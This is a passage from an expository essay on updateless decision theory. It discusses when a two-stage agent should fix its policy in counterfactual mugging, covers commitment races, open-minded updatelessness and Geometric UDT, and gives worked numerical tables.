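If a two-stage agent chooses its policy after too few steps of computation, its beliefs will be poor and it may not even understand Omega's offer, but after too many steps it will already know how the coin landed. Demski wants the agent to choose after its logical inductor's beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the fact that it should ignore. He admits that policy selection gives no guidance on when that is.

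He thinks the trade-off is real and not just a fault of his method. To pay even when the coin is easy to calculate, an agent has to choose its policy earlier, while it still takes crazier possibilities seriously. If the digit takes a billion steps to calculate, the agent can learn a lot of mathematics in the selection stage and still be unsure of the digit. To be unsure whether 2 + 2 = 4, it would have to know almost nothing, and then it might not know that $10,000 is more than $100.

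### How the stakes change the limits

Let *q* be the probability that the selection stage assigns to tails. With Nesov's stakes, it chooses to pay if *q* is below about 0.990, the same limit as for a biased coin. If Omega offers only $2 and asks for $1, the limit is 2/3, where (1 − *q*) × $2 equals *q* × $1.

With a digit of pi, the stakes hardly matter, because *q* stays near 0.5 until the calculation finishes and then jumps to 0 or 1. Evidence about other mathematical facts can build up gradually. Suppose the coin counts as tails if a certain large number is prime and heads if it is composite, and the agent starts at even odds. The agent has a quick test that every prime passes and that a composite number passes a quarter of the time, and it can repeat the test with fresh random choices. Each pass multiplies the odds of tails by four. If the number keeps passing, the selection stage would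 choose as follows.

| Tests passed | Probability of tails | $2 reward, $1 payment | $10,000 reward, $100 payment | $1 million reward, $100 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| 1 | 0.8 | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| 3 | 0.985 | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| 4 | 0.996 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| 6 | 0.9998 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| 7 | 0.99994 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

How late the agent can safely choose its policy therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the coin. With Nesov's stakes it can run three tests first, but with the smallest stakes it has to choose before running any.

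A large reward also makes it safer to choose early. Suppose the selection stage is unsure whether Omega really rewards payers, and gives this a probability *r*. Paying then looks better than refusing if

*q* / (1 − *q*) < *r* × reward / payment.

At even odds and with Nesov's stakes, *r* only has to be above 0.01. With a $2 prize and a $1 payment, it has to be above 0.5. The larger the prize is relative to the payment, the wider the range of stopping points at which the agent knows enough but not too much. That range may be empty. If the agent needs 1,000 steps to understand the offer and only 200 to calculate the coin, no stopping point works.

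### The cost of a slow-growing f

With a slower-growing f, the agent pays on more coins but takes longer to make its first reasonable choices. Demski doesn't quantify this trade-off, but the calculation is short. Suppose the inductor's beliefs become sensible after 30 steps, which is far too optimistic.

| f(*n*) | *n* needed for 30 selection steps | Selection steps when *n* is a billion |
|---|---|---|
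| Half of *n* | 60 | 500 million |
| Square root of *n* | 900 | About 31,600 |
| Base-2 logarithm of *n* | About 1 billion | About 30 |

The right-hand column also shows which coins the agent pays for. When *n* is a billion, an agent that uses the square root can calculate any coin that takes fewer than about 31,600 steps, and it will refuse to pay if such a coin lands tails. An agent that uses the logarithm can't calculate even very easy coins before it chooses a program, but it has only 30 steps to make that choice, which is hardly enough to read the offer.

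### Letting the agent decide when to stop

The version of UDT in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* doesn't seem to need a fixed f, because the agent can keep deciding to think for another period before it chooses a program.

Someone still has to choose the length of the first period. If it is ten steps, the agent decides whether to keep thinking using only the beliefs it formed in those ten steps. If the agent is confident of something silly, it sees no reason to wait, because it expects further thought to confirm what it already believes. If the first period is a billion steps, the agent may calculate the digit before it can commit itself. Like Demski's selection stage, the first period must therefore be neither too short nor too long.

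An agent that can wait needs less computation in the selection stage, because its early beliefs only have to be good enough for it to recognize that it doesn't know a good program yet. However, logical induction doesn't guarantee even that.

The designer could use a still earlier calculation to choose the length of the first period, but then the designer would have to choose a length for that calculation too. A related puzzle arises for any agent whose thinking uses time or other resources. According to Schwarz's *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, decision theory seems to imply that such an agent should never calculate expected utilities, because it could immediately take whichever option the calculation would favour and save those resources.

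The natural reply is that the agent doesn't know which option that is. It then has to decide whether finding out is worth the computation, and that decision takes computation too. At some point the agent must start or stop thinking without having calculated whether it should. In UDT2, the designer settles this by choosing the length of the first period.

### Leaving the number open, or setting it by hand

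Garrabrant proposed a two-stage design that leaves the amount of computation for selection as a parameter. This parameter is the stage of a logical inductor that the agent uses to choose its policy. He hoped to prove that the agent does well if the parameter is high enough and the problems are far enough along in a series of increasingly hard ones.

The order of those two conditions matters. First someone fixes a stage at which the inductor's beliefs are good, say the millionth. Then they consider only problems whose coins are too hard for that stage. This ensures a gap between having sensible beliefs and knowing the coin, because the problems can always be made harder. But we couldn't learn from such a result whether the millionth stage is late enough, or what to do when the coin is already given. Garrabrant granted that his plan doesn't solve the problem, but said it might show what we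 would get if we did solve it.

Another design for logical inductors tries to get by with less from the early stage. To estimate what would follow from an action it is unlikely to take, the agent combines the inductor's beliefs at an early step *k* with its beliefs at a late step *n*:

P(φ | ψ) = Σ_*y* P_*k*(φ | ψ and Y = *y*) × P_*n*(Y = *y*).

Here ψ might be "the agent takes both boxes" and φ might be a statement about what it earns. The early market's beliefs supply the link between the action and its results, while the late beliefs supply the facts about Y, a quantity that is independent of the action under the early market's beliefs.

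The design's main example is a variant of Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor fills the opaque box with $1 million times its probability that the agent will take only that box, and the other box contains $1,000. The agent also gets an extra $1 million for taking both boxes if a mathematical statement X is true. The agent can work out whether X is true, but the predictor can only give it a probability of 0.5. The agent should therefore take both boxes only if X is true. With this policy, the predictor gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5 and puts $500,000 in the opaque box.

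Suppose X is false. If the agent evaluates taking both boxes using only its early beliefs, it expects nothing from the opaque box, $1,000 from the other and a 50% chance of the extra million, which totals $501,000. That beats the $500,000 it expects from taking one box, so it takes both when it shouldn't. If it uses its late knowledge that X is false, taking both is worth only $1,000, and it takes one. The combined estimate lets the agent use what it has learned about X while keeping the early link between its choice and the prediction.

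The design comes with a theorem that some suitable *k* exists, and the proof picks one smaller than the computing budget of the weakest predictor in the problem. This rule is definite and matches the requirement that the selection stage finish within the predictor's budget. But the agent can't find *k* itself, so the designer has to know how strong the predictors are and set *k* by hand. The design also chooses single actions rather than programs, and there is only a hope that a version of it would pay in counterfactual mugging. A later correction warns of major flaws, including that the theorem and examples need a different measure of information from the one in the write-up.

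### A chain of selection stages

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked in a comment on Demski's post why the agent shouldn't have more than one selection stage. It could run its inductor for f(f(*n*)) steps and use the resulting beliefs to decide how to use its beliefs after f(*n*) steps to choose a program. That program would use the agent's beliefs after *n* steps.

The extra stage helps if a good way of choosing is easier to recognise than a good program. A very early stage might work out only that the next stage will be wiser and that it should ignore the answer to Omega's question, and leave everything else to the next stage. But the first stage must make even this choice with very little computation. If *n* is a billion and f is the square root, the first stage gets about 178 steps and the second about 31,600. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the first stage gets about five steps. To give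 it 30, *n* would have to be 2^(2^30), a number with more than 300 million digits.

Martín Soto replied that a chain does seem intuitively better, and that he and Demski had tried something like it. Each added stage gives the agent more protection against facts it would do better not to act on, but it also gives more control to a very early stage, which makes sillier decisions. Soto concluded that the question of how fast f should grow remains.

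Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He thought an AI that is too updateless could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that updates too much could miss out on cooperating with agents elsewhere in a multiverse that reason as it does.

### Whether a general rule is possible

Demski had asked whether anything formal could be said about the best time to choose. He said he would be surprised if there were a principled way to find it, but also surprised if there were nothing formal to say. Soto answers that the general problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". An inductor's early beliefs are chaotic because it has updated on too little information, and it knows things it should have ignored because it has updated on too much. To stop in the right place, the agent would already have to know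 exactly which information to use. It could know this only by thinking for a long time, in which case it has already updated, or by happening to start with the right prior.

Soto doesn't offer a formal proof, but a simple example supports part of his claim. Two situations could look identical to an agent for the first 1,000 steps. In one, the thousandth step completes the calculation of Omega's coin. In the other, there is no Omega, and the agent needs 2,000 steps to find a decent program. The agent has to choose before step 1,000 in the first situation and after step 2,000 in the second, but it can't tell them apart in time, so no stopping rule gets both right. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely each situation is under the agent's prior.

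No stopping rule can therefore work in every possible world, but one could still work well for a particular range of problems. Suppose a designer has estimated, for various numbers of steps, how often the selection stage would have sensible beliefs and how often it would have calculated the coin's result. The figures here are invented and assume that the agent gains the usual $4,950 if its beliefs are sensible and it hasn't calculated the result, and nothing otherwise.

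| Selection steps | Beliefs are sensible | Has calculated the coin | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0% | $990 |
| 10,000 | 70% | 5% | $3,217.50 |
| 1 million | 95% | 40% | $2,722.50 |
| 1 billion | 99% | 90% | $445.50 |

Of these, 10,000 steps is the best, and no paradox prevents us from finding this out. Soto accepts that we can learn by looking at the world, or by consulting our intuitions, that some choices of f work better than others for the problems we actually meet, but he denies that we could learn this from mathematics alone. However, the designer's percentages come from the designer's own thinking, which might also have gone on for too long or not long enough.

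The second part of Soto's argument is less convincing. It holds that an agent can learn what to ignore only by thinking until it has already updated on it. But an agent can know that a digit of pi will decide Omega's game, that the digit is hard to calculate and that it would do better not to let the digit influence its policy, without knowing the digit. f counts a million steps spent on the rules of Omega's game the same as a million spent calculating pi, although they are very different for the agent. So part of the difficulty may come from measuring ignorance by the number of steps. A selection stage that could control what it thought about might safely think for much longer. Logical inductors lack this control because their traders bet on whatever they can.

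Soto's argument also assumes that beliefs can improve only by taking in new mathematical facts. Benson-Tilsen hopes for a "thin" prior, which an agent could calculate in ever more detail without learning such facts. If one existed, the assumption would be false and the selection stage could run for any length of time. Nobody has produced one, so the argument is stronger as a claim about existing methods than about all possible methods.

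Yudkowsky objected to Soto's wider case against updatelessness, arguing that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant because it responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the trade-off is about how much an agent should let its later actions depend on what it learns. In a two-stage agent, the selection stage has to decide in advance which discoveries its program should respond to, and it can decide badly.

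### Putting a price on thinking

Economists and computer scientists have a different reason for limiting how long an agent thinks, which is that thinking takes time and money. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a game in which you say whether a large number is prime. You get $2 if you are right, lose $1,000 if you are wrong, and get $1 if you decline to answer, so answering is worthwhile only if you are more than 99.9% sure. Standard game theory treats computation as free, so the best strategy is to work out the answer however large the number is, but most people would take the dollar once the number got long enough.

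In this theory, an agent chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a program, instead of choosing an action. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give the version for a single agent. The expected utility of a program M is

Σ_{*s*,*t*} Pr(*s*, *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*, O(M, *s*, *t*), C(M, *s*, *t*)),

where *s* is the state of the world and *t* is the input, such as the number to test. O is what the program outputs, and C is its complexity, which might be its running time. The utility *u* can go down as C goes up. Some of the states are mathematically impossible, because the agent may be unsure whether a number is prime or how long a program takes to run. An agent like this can give weight to a world in which an even digit of pi is odd.

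Charging an agent for thinking can give it a definite point at which to stop. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent can read as many signals as it likes before guessing a hidden bit, but it pays for each one. Suppose each signal is right 80% of the time and costs a cent, a correct guess earns $1, and the agent goes with the majority. With five signals, it guesses correctly 94.2% of the time and earns an average of 89.2 cents after costs. It earns 89.7 cents with seven signals and 89.0 with nine, so it should read seven.

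The agent has a different reason to stop computing at the selection stage. Calculating the digit before choosing a program lowers its expected reward by $4,950, and would do so even if calculation were free. A penalty for computation doesn't capture this loss, because the penalty depends on how much the agent computes, not on what it learns.

In the theory, it matters a lot whether the agent chooses its program before or after it sees the input, but only because computation is penalized. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) gives the example of an agent that must say whether a number is prime. Once the number is given, the best program is one of two trivial ones, which just print "prime" or "not prime" and halt, but the agent doesn't know which. If it has to choose before it sees the number, it needs a program that does well on many numbers, and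 there may be no fast one. Halpern and Pass say that whether to assume the agent chooses before or after depends on the application.

Their measure of the value of information shows why timing matters for Omega. They imagine a secret locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, but it is valuable because it cuts the number of combinations to try from 2^40 to 2^20. To measure this value, they usually let the agent learn the information and then choose the best program. They also define a version in which the agent first chooses a program that then takes the information as input, but consider it less suitable for this purpose.

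For Omega's game, we should use the alternative measure, in which the agent chooses its program before learning the digit. Complexity can be almost anything in this framework, so we could include Omega's rule by giving a program high complexity on heads if it would refuse on tails. An agent that has to choose first chooses to pay, so learning the digit is correctly worth nothing to it. The usual measure lets the agent choose after learning the digit, so it could refuse when the digit is even and pay when it is odd. That would seem to be worth $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying, so the usual measure values learning the digit at $50. But Omega doesn't reward an agent that would have refused on tails, so this agent would get nothing.

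The framework can therefore recommend paying, but only if someone has already specified when the agent chooses and what it believes then. Halpern and Pass don't count the computation the agent uses to work out which program is best, and they assume it already has the probabilities it needs. These are the parts of the problem that f is supposed to settle. Halpern and Pass note that including the computation for both would be fairly easy, but that it would then be unclear what an optimal decision is for an agent that doesn't yet have all its probabilities and utilities.

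One proposed way forward looks a lot like UDT2. The agent starts with a few programs that it understands, one of which is to think. Thinking may produce new programs or better estimates of how good the known ones are, and the agent stops thinking when it believes it has enough good options. As in UDT2, the weakness is that the agent's first estimates determine whether it thinks at all.

Halpern and Pass also mention starting with a set of probabilities and picking the option whose expected utility is best in the worst case. A selection stage that doesn't trust its early beliefs might use this rule as a precaution, but in the mugging it would make the most ignorant agents refuse to pay. If the agent allows probabilities of tails between 0.1 and 0.9, paying is worth at least $910, so it pays. If it allows anything from 0 to 1, the worst case is that tails is certain and paying loses $100, so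 it refuses. The selection stage would therefore have to learn quite a lot about the coin before it was willing to pay.

### Rivals who want to choose first

The best number of steps depends on what other agents do, as well as on the agent, the coin and the stakes. In a reply to Garrabrant, Dai pointed out that if several groups are building AIs, each has a reason to give its AI's first stage less time than would otherwise be best. An AI that chooses sooner can commit itself before its rivals do, hoping they will take its commitment as given. It also avoids learning about their commitments and having to give way. Dai called this a costly arms race and said he would like to avoid it but didn't know how.

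A small bargaining game with invented numbers shows how this could work. Two AIs have to divide $10. If both think for a long time before choosing a program, they split the money evenly. If only one chooses hastily, it commits to demanding $9 and the other settles for $1. Each hasty program has a 20% chance of going wrong and leaving both with nothing. If both AIs are hasty, they split the money evenly as long as neither program goes wrong. Each entry is the first AI's expected payoff.

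| First AI | Second AI thinks for long | Second AI is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks for long | $5.00 | $0.80 |
| Is hasty | $7.20 | $3.20 |

Being hasty is better for each designer whatever the other does, so each AI ends up with $3.20 when it could have had $5. If both hasty programs demanded $9 instead, they would get nothing. Once both designers have cut the first stage to a thousand steps, each can gain by cutting it to a hundred.

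People who study these problems call this a commitment race. Rushing to commit is most tempting when slower agents simply make the best of whatever commitments they discover. A thoughtful AI could instead respond to a rival that has committed to demanding $9 by accepting the remaining $1 only 55% of the time. Even if hasty programs never went wrong, the rival would then get $4.95 on average, less than the $5 it could have had by thinking for longer. A designer who foresees this response has no reason to rush, though the response costs the thoughtful AI 45 cents on average whenever it meets a hasty rival.

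Soto thinks such policies help in practice but don't remove the problem. The thoughtful AI needs an early commitment of its own to keep it from giving in because of what it learns about its rival. The policy also depends on what the AI considers a fair share. If one AI thinks it deserves $6 and the other thinks an even split is fair, each will treat the other as a bully and punish it.

More intelligence may not help much with bargaining either. Soto compares bargaining to trying to beat a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve. Smarter agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a little more than their share.

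One reader of Soto's work proposed avoiding the race by letting the agent update on everything it calculates and be updateless only about what it observes. In terms of f, the selection stage would get all the computation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still pays Omega when the coin is ordinary. It would refuse to pay if the coin were a digit of pi that it had calculated, but the reader didn't expect this to happen often and thought the agent could sometimes make up for it by building another agent that was bound to pay.

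Soto replied that the line between what an agent calculates and what it observes isn't sharp, and he doubted that everyone would respect it. If all other agents gave up trying to gain from early commitments, he would be happy to do the same, but some might start with different beliefs and commit before they had thought it through. An agent that refuses to race to commit first avoids making hasty commitments itself, but it remains vulnerable to agents that do race.

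### Choosing before the agent knows what it wants

Ngo has raised another objection to a very short first stage. The early agent in UDT2 has less information and less time than the later one, but is supposed to have the same utility function. He finds this suspicious, because if the agent goes so far back that it doesn't know who or where it is, it's unclear how it could know what it cares about.

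The early agent could instead choose a program that takes the later agent's utility function as an input. It would then have to pick the program that did best on average across the utility functions it might end up with, but there is no standard way to compare satisfaction between utility functions. Ngo concluded that the agent would need to go back to earlier preferences as well as earlier beliefs. Those preferences would include some about how its values should develop, and the agent would use them to choose both a program and a way of learning what it values.

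A critic answered that the agent could treat its utility as an unknown quantity to maximise, and find out later whether dogs or apples produce more of it. The critic added that real agents don't work this way, and that such an agent could be mugged by worlds in which it cares about things that are easy to get.

Ngo didn't think this was always bad. He imagined a world where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and another where the reverse is true. You want paperclips, but you are in the lollipop world. An agent that wants lollipops tells you that it had committed to giving you all its resources in the paperclip world if you would give it all of yours in this one. Suppose that each agent's resources make 100 of the easy product or 10 of the hard one. If you hand yours over, you lose 10 paperclips here, but the deal would have gained you 100 in the paperclip world. If the two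 worlds were equally likely, the deal gains you 45 paperclips on average, so an updateless agent accepts it.

Another reader pointed out that people working on UDT2 had assumed an agent's preferences were fixed and separate from its knowledge. On that assumption, the early agent already knew what it wanted, and going back to its beliefs was a way to stop the agent from losing interest in possibilities it had since ruled out. Ngo's objection applies to agents that, like people, have to work out what they value. Such an agent needs a selection stage long enough to form some idea of its values, and it might also learn how the coin landed from the same thinking.

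## Letting the early choice be revised

UDT 1.1 keeps one prior for its whole life, and a two-stage agent keeps one program for a whole problem, so either agent is stuck with a poor early choice. Since 2023, several people have looked for ways to let an agent revise an early choice without losing what it gained by choosing early.

### The same coin every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging. The coin lands tails, so you pay Omega $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says it will ask every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, each week Omega would have given you $10,000 if you would have paid that week on tails.

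An agent that keeps its prior of 0.5 values each payment at the usual $4,950. Suppose it counts a dollar next week as worth γ dollars now, where γ is slightly below 1. Paying for the first *k* weeks and then refusing is worth

$4,950 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(*k*−1)).

Every extra week adds something positive, so the best policy is never to stop.

Over 100 weeks, the average gain is the same as with a new coin each week, but the risk is very different.

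| Paying for 100 weeks | Average gain | Chance of ending up behind |
|---|---|---|
| A new coin each week | $495,000 | Less than 1 in 10^30 |
| The same coin every week | $495,000 | 1 in 2 |

A single heads in 100 tosses covers all the payments if Omega tosses a new coin each time, but no payment will ever bring you anything when every request depends on the same coin that landed tails. Demski expects many people who happily paid the first time to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and even more foolish if Omega uses a digit of pi.

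Not everyone feels this. One reader said the repeated mugging was no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another pointed out that you learn nothing relevant after the first week, so it is hard to say why week 100 should differ from week 1. The same reader suggested that, in the pi version, the payments might stop on the day you would have worked out the digit if Omega had never turned up. Demski admitted that the repeated mugging mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and came to prefer a different example.

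### A prior with lizards in it

UDT pays Omega only if nothing else in the agent's prior gives it a reason to refuse, as the example of No-mega, the being that rewards refusers, showed. Demski finds this condition implausible for a realistic agent, because such an agent needs a very broad prior to learn anything at all, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave it a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards approve of updating and reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. Paying Omega on Earth is worth 0.5 × $4,950, and refusing is worth half the lizards' reward, so the agent refuses if that reward is above $4,950. If its prior gave Lizard World a chance of one in a million, the reward would have to exceed about $4.95 billion for the agent to refuse. Both thresholds stay the same however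 much evidence the agent has since seen that it lives on Earth.

One reader objected that updating agents have this problem too. A Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a God who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that evidence can lower an updating agent's probability for such a God, and that a teacher can correct its estimates directly. Neither helps a UDT agent, which goes on using the probability it gave Lizard World at the start. Another reader thought that worlds with the opposite rewards would cancel out Lizard World. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he didn't expect everything to cancel.

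### Beliefs that lag behind

Demski's simplest remedy is to let the agent's standpoint move forward, but slowly. Let P_*t* be the agent's beliefs after it has updated on everything it has seen by time *t*. Under a condition he calls Eventual Learning, the agent at time *t* uses UDT with P_*s*(*t*) as its prior, where *s*(*t*) lags behind *t* but grows without limit. (Demski writes this function as f, but it counts observations, not the steps of a selection stage.)

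Suppose the agent hears "tails" in week 10 of its life. It keeps paying until its lagging beliefs include week 10.

| *s*(*t*) | Weeks in which it pays | Total lost on tails | Total gained on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* (no lag) | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Square root of *t* | 90 | $9,000 | $900,000 |
| Base-2 logarithm of *t* | 1,014 | $101,400 | $10.14 million |
| Fixed at the start | All | No limit | No limit |

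If Omega brings a new coin each week, the agents in the middle two rows can keep paying, because their beliefs always lag too far behind to include the latest toss. They also eventually learn that they live on Earth and stop trying to please the lizards.

Soto calls an agent of this kind "slow-learning policy selection" and thinks it describes real agents much better than strict updatelessness does. The idea builds on Demski's policy selection, where the early market also gets more time as the problems go on, so the part of the agent that selects the policy learns too, but more slowly than the part that acts. Soto also doubts that a person could fix a policy for the whole future from their present state of mind. Trying to would be like planning a move in a board game and then discovering that the rules forbid it.

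Doing this means giving up reflective consistency. In week 9, an agent that uses the square root already knows, if someone has told it the rules, that it will stop paying in week 100. By its week-9 standards, each payment it misses from then on loses $4,950. It would therefore sign a contract to keep paying forever, or rewrite itself as an agent with a fixed prior. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how completely UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

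He also considers keeping UDT but restricting the prior so that UDT eventually behaves as if it had updated on each thing it has seen. This means limiting how much one possible world can depend on what the agent does in another. The agent would then remain reflectively consistent, as UDT agents are supposed to be, but it couldn't take seriously an Omega who promises to keep coming back forever.

An imaginary critic in Demski's post says that this amounts to advising people to be delusional, since nothing stops reality from containing such an Omega. Demski compares the restriction to a common assumption in learning theory, that the world contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes that assumption, but without one like it, exploring isn't rational. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power would satisfy the restriction anyway, because it can believe in only finitely many links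 between worlds at a time.

### Thinking of something new

The name "open-minded updatelessness" comes from an earlier, more cautious proposal. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) deals with possibilities that an agent has never thought of, as distinct from those it has thought of and finds unlikely. For example, someone playing a board game may not know that a certain rule exists, and so gives it no probability at all.

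Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor foresees how Alice will respond to each of its possible moves, then moves first. Alice scores 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will dare no matter what it does, so her best policy seems to be to always dare.

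Then Alice sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare regardless. A closed-minded agent ignores this new possibility and keeps its policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had known about crazy predictors, and adopts the best policy under that prior. If Alice thinks she should have considered the two types of predictor equally likely, she compares these scores.

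| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded, always dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded, swerves once she thinks of crazy predictors | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She swerves. If she had put the chance of a crazy predictor below 10%, she would have stuck with daring, as the closed-minded agent does.

Open-mindedness can let others exploit an agent, as the column for the normal predictor shows. That predictor foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and lose her nerve. It therefore dares, and she scores −1, where a closed-minded driver would have scored 0. Macé and colleagues define a second version of open-mindedness, in which the agent ignores a new thought whenever acting on it would let someone exploit the agent in this way. In this game, such an agent always dares. No agent can both always avoid exploitation and always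 follow the policy that is best under its improved prior. Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that follows the better policy and is sometimes exploited.

Alice replaces her prior with one that covers more possibilities, but she still doesn't condition on her observations, including having seen the predictor dare. In Demski's weekly Omega, an agent that is open-minded in this original sense would keep paying forever, because it always knew that a coin can land tails, so hearing "tails" doesn't bring a new possibility to mind. It would stop only if it thought of something that changed its prior a great deal. For example, if it occurred to the agent that Omega might own a coin with two tails, it would still pay unless it thought it should have given that coin a probability of more than about 98%.

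The same coin shows why it is hard to choose the new prior. A popular rule, "reverse Bayesianism", keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Heads and tails were equally likely before the agent thought of the two-tailed coin, so the rule would keep them equally likely afterwards, even though the new possibility favours tails. Philosophers have rejected the rule as a general principle for reasons like this. Macé and colleagues leave open how to choose the prior and set logical uncertainty aside.

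They also ask when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. It might do so to save computation, because it fears that later thoughts would give it beliefs or wishes it doesn't now endorse, or because others treat closed-minded agents better, as the normal predictor does. In each case, the agent isn't reflectively consistent. Soto concluded that open-mindedness doesn't remove the conflict between learning and commitment, and is only a way to explore which partial commitments look safest. A defender replied that if the agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would hurt it, and finds that reason likely enough, then under the theory it should stop being open-minded. If it knows no such reason, assuming one exists would be arbitrary.

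One of the 2023 proposal's creators commented on Demski's post that they had meant a prior to change both when the agent becomes aware of new possibilities and when it reflects on its principles for setting priors. Demski's version relies mostly on the second kind of change. LessWrong's reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, is broader still, covering any theory that allows some changes of probability without fully updating on the evidence.

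### Not knowing which prior is right

Demski imagines a critic who insists that UDT gives up money in the actual world only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that the reason is only as good as the prior it comes from. The critic says that an agent has to trust its own prior, since it expects no other beliefs to serve it better. Demski replies that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are better than hers because he has seen more, or that her own beliefs will be better next year, without knowing what those beliefs are.

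The critic answers that UDT can already use such beliefs by treating them as information to respond to. That is correct in principle, but the agent would have to consider in advance every state that a larger and better-informed mind might be in, and a small mind lacks the capacity to do this.

Demski's main argument concerns an AI meant to act on human beliefs. Suppose its designers have the right utility function but can't tell which of two priors, P_1 and P_2, is theirs, though the AI will be able to find out. By the standards of P_1, an AI that gave any real weight to P_2 would cause a catastrophe. The designers want the AI to learn which prior is right and then forget the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, because they too are still working out which prior to use. He concludes that an agent should update on discoveries about the right prior even if it is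 updateless about coin flips.

One reader didn't see why this needs any updating. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs you $10,000, and you could find out which is which with a long calculation. A UDT agent does the calculation and opens the envelope with the $100 if it has enough time, and opens neither if it doesn't.

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a fuller answer, using the example of an AI that doesn't know whether people value puppies or rainbows. The two are equally likely, and the AI will find out within seconds of being switched on. It can make puppies worth 90 units or rainbows worth 100. If people's values cover only the world they live in, an AI using UDT learns what they want and provides it, as in the case of the envelopes. But people might also care about what happens in worlds where they would have had different values. Demski calls such values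 "nosy neighbours". The table gives the average value of each policy.

| Policy | Ordinary values | Nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

With nosy values, UDT always makes rainbows, even when it knows perfectly well that it is dealing with people who love puppies.

### A bargain among possible selves

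Scott Garrabrant and another researcher suggested to Demski that updateless choice could be seen as a bargain between possible worlds, in which the others can't simply outvote any one world. In Demski's first illustration, the repeated mugging, you start with $500, Omega will ask five times about the same toss, and you choose how often to pay. Paying every time maximises your average wealth across heads and tails. Demski instead maximises the product of your final wealth on heads and your final wealth on tails, as the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining recommends if both sides get nothing when they fail to agree.

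| Times you pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

You pay twice and then stop. This matches the intuition that a few payments are reasonable and endless ones aren't, but the result depends on what happens without a deal. The self that sees tails could refuse a deal and keep its $500, so it has no reason to agree to one. Demski concedes this and supposes the payments would have to be part of a larger bargain that also offers the tails self something.

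*Geometric UDT* makes the idea precise. It divides the prior into hypotheses and takes as its fallback, π_0, the policy that an updating agent would follow. It then chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains,

Π_*i* (E_*i*(*u* | π) − E_*i*(*u* | π_0)),

where E_*i* is the expected utility under hypothesis *i*. No hypothesis may end up worse off than under the fallback. With nosy values, the fallback gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Always making rainbows would give them 0 and 200, so the puppy hypothesis rejects it, and the AI makes what people turn out to value.

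Whether the agent accepts Omega's original offer depends on how its prior is divided into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, and the agent refuses. If "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under it, and the agent pays, every week if Omega keeps returning. So someone still has to decide which facts the agent should treat as settled once it learns them, and here they do so by choosing how to divide the hypotheses.

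Demski points out that the chosen policy is also the best one under some prior, which he calls the "fair" prior, as opposed to the agent's "honest" one. An agent that judged its own design by the fair prior might therefore keep that design. But under the honest prior, always making rainbows is worth 100 and the bargain only 95, so an agent that judged by that prior would prefer to replace itself.

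The reader who had raised the envelopes thought that UDT was right about nosy values, because people who don't care which world they are in have no reason to find out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this would be so if the even odds described people's actual preferences, but that here they describe uncertainty about people's true values. He claimed that Geometric UDT does better by those true values, whichever they turn out to be. His figures support this only in comparison with the updating fallback. The bargain protects people from the worst outcome, but if they really have nosy rainbow values, it gives them 100, while always making rainbows gives them 200.

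The method also fails if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so no acceptable policy lets either gain. The product is then zero for every acceptable policy, and the agent can't tell a good one from a bad one. Demski expects this to happen often when machine learning supplies the hypotheses. He suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" that is very likely to include what people value, but he doesn't say how to choose the coalition.

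### Agents that start from different priors

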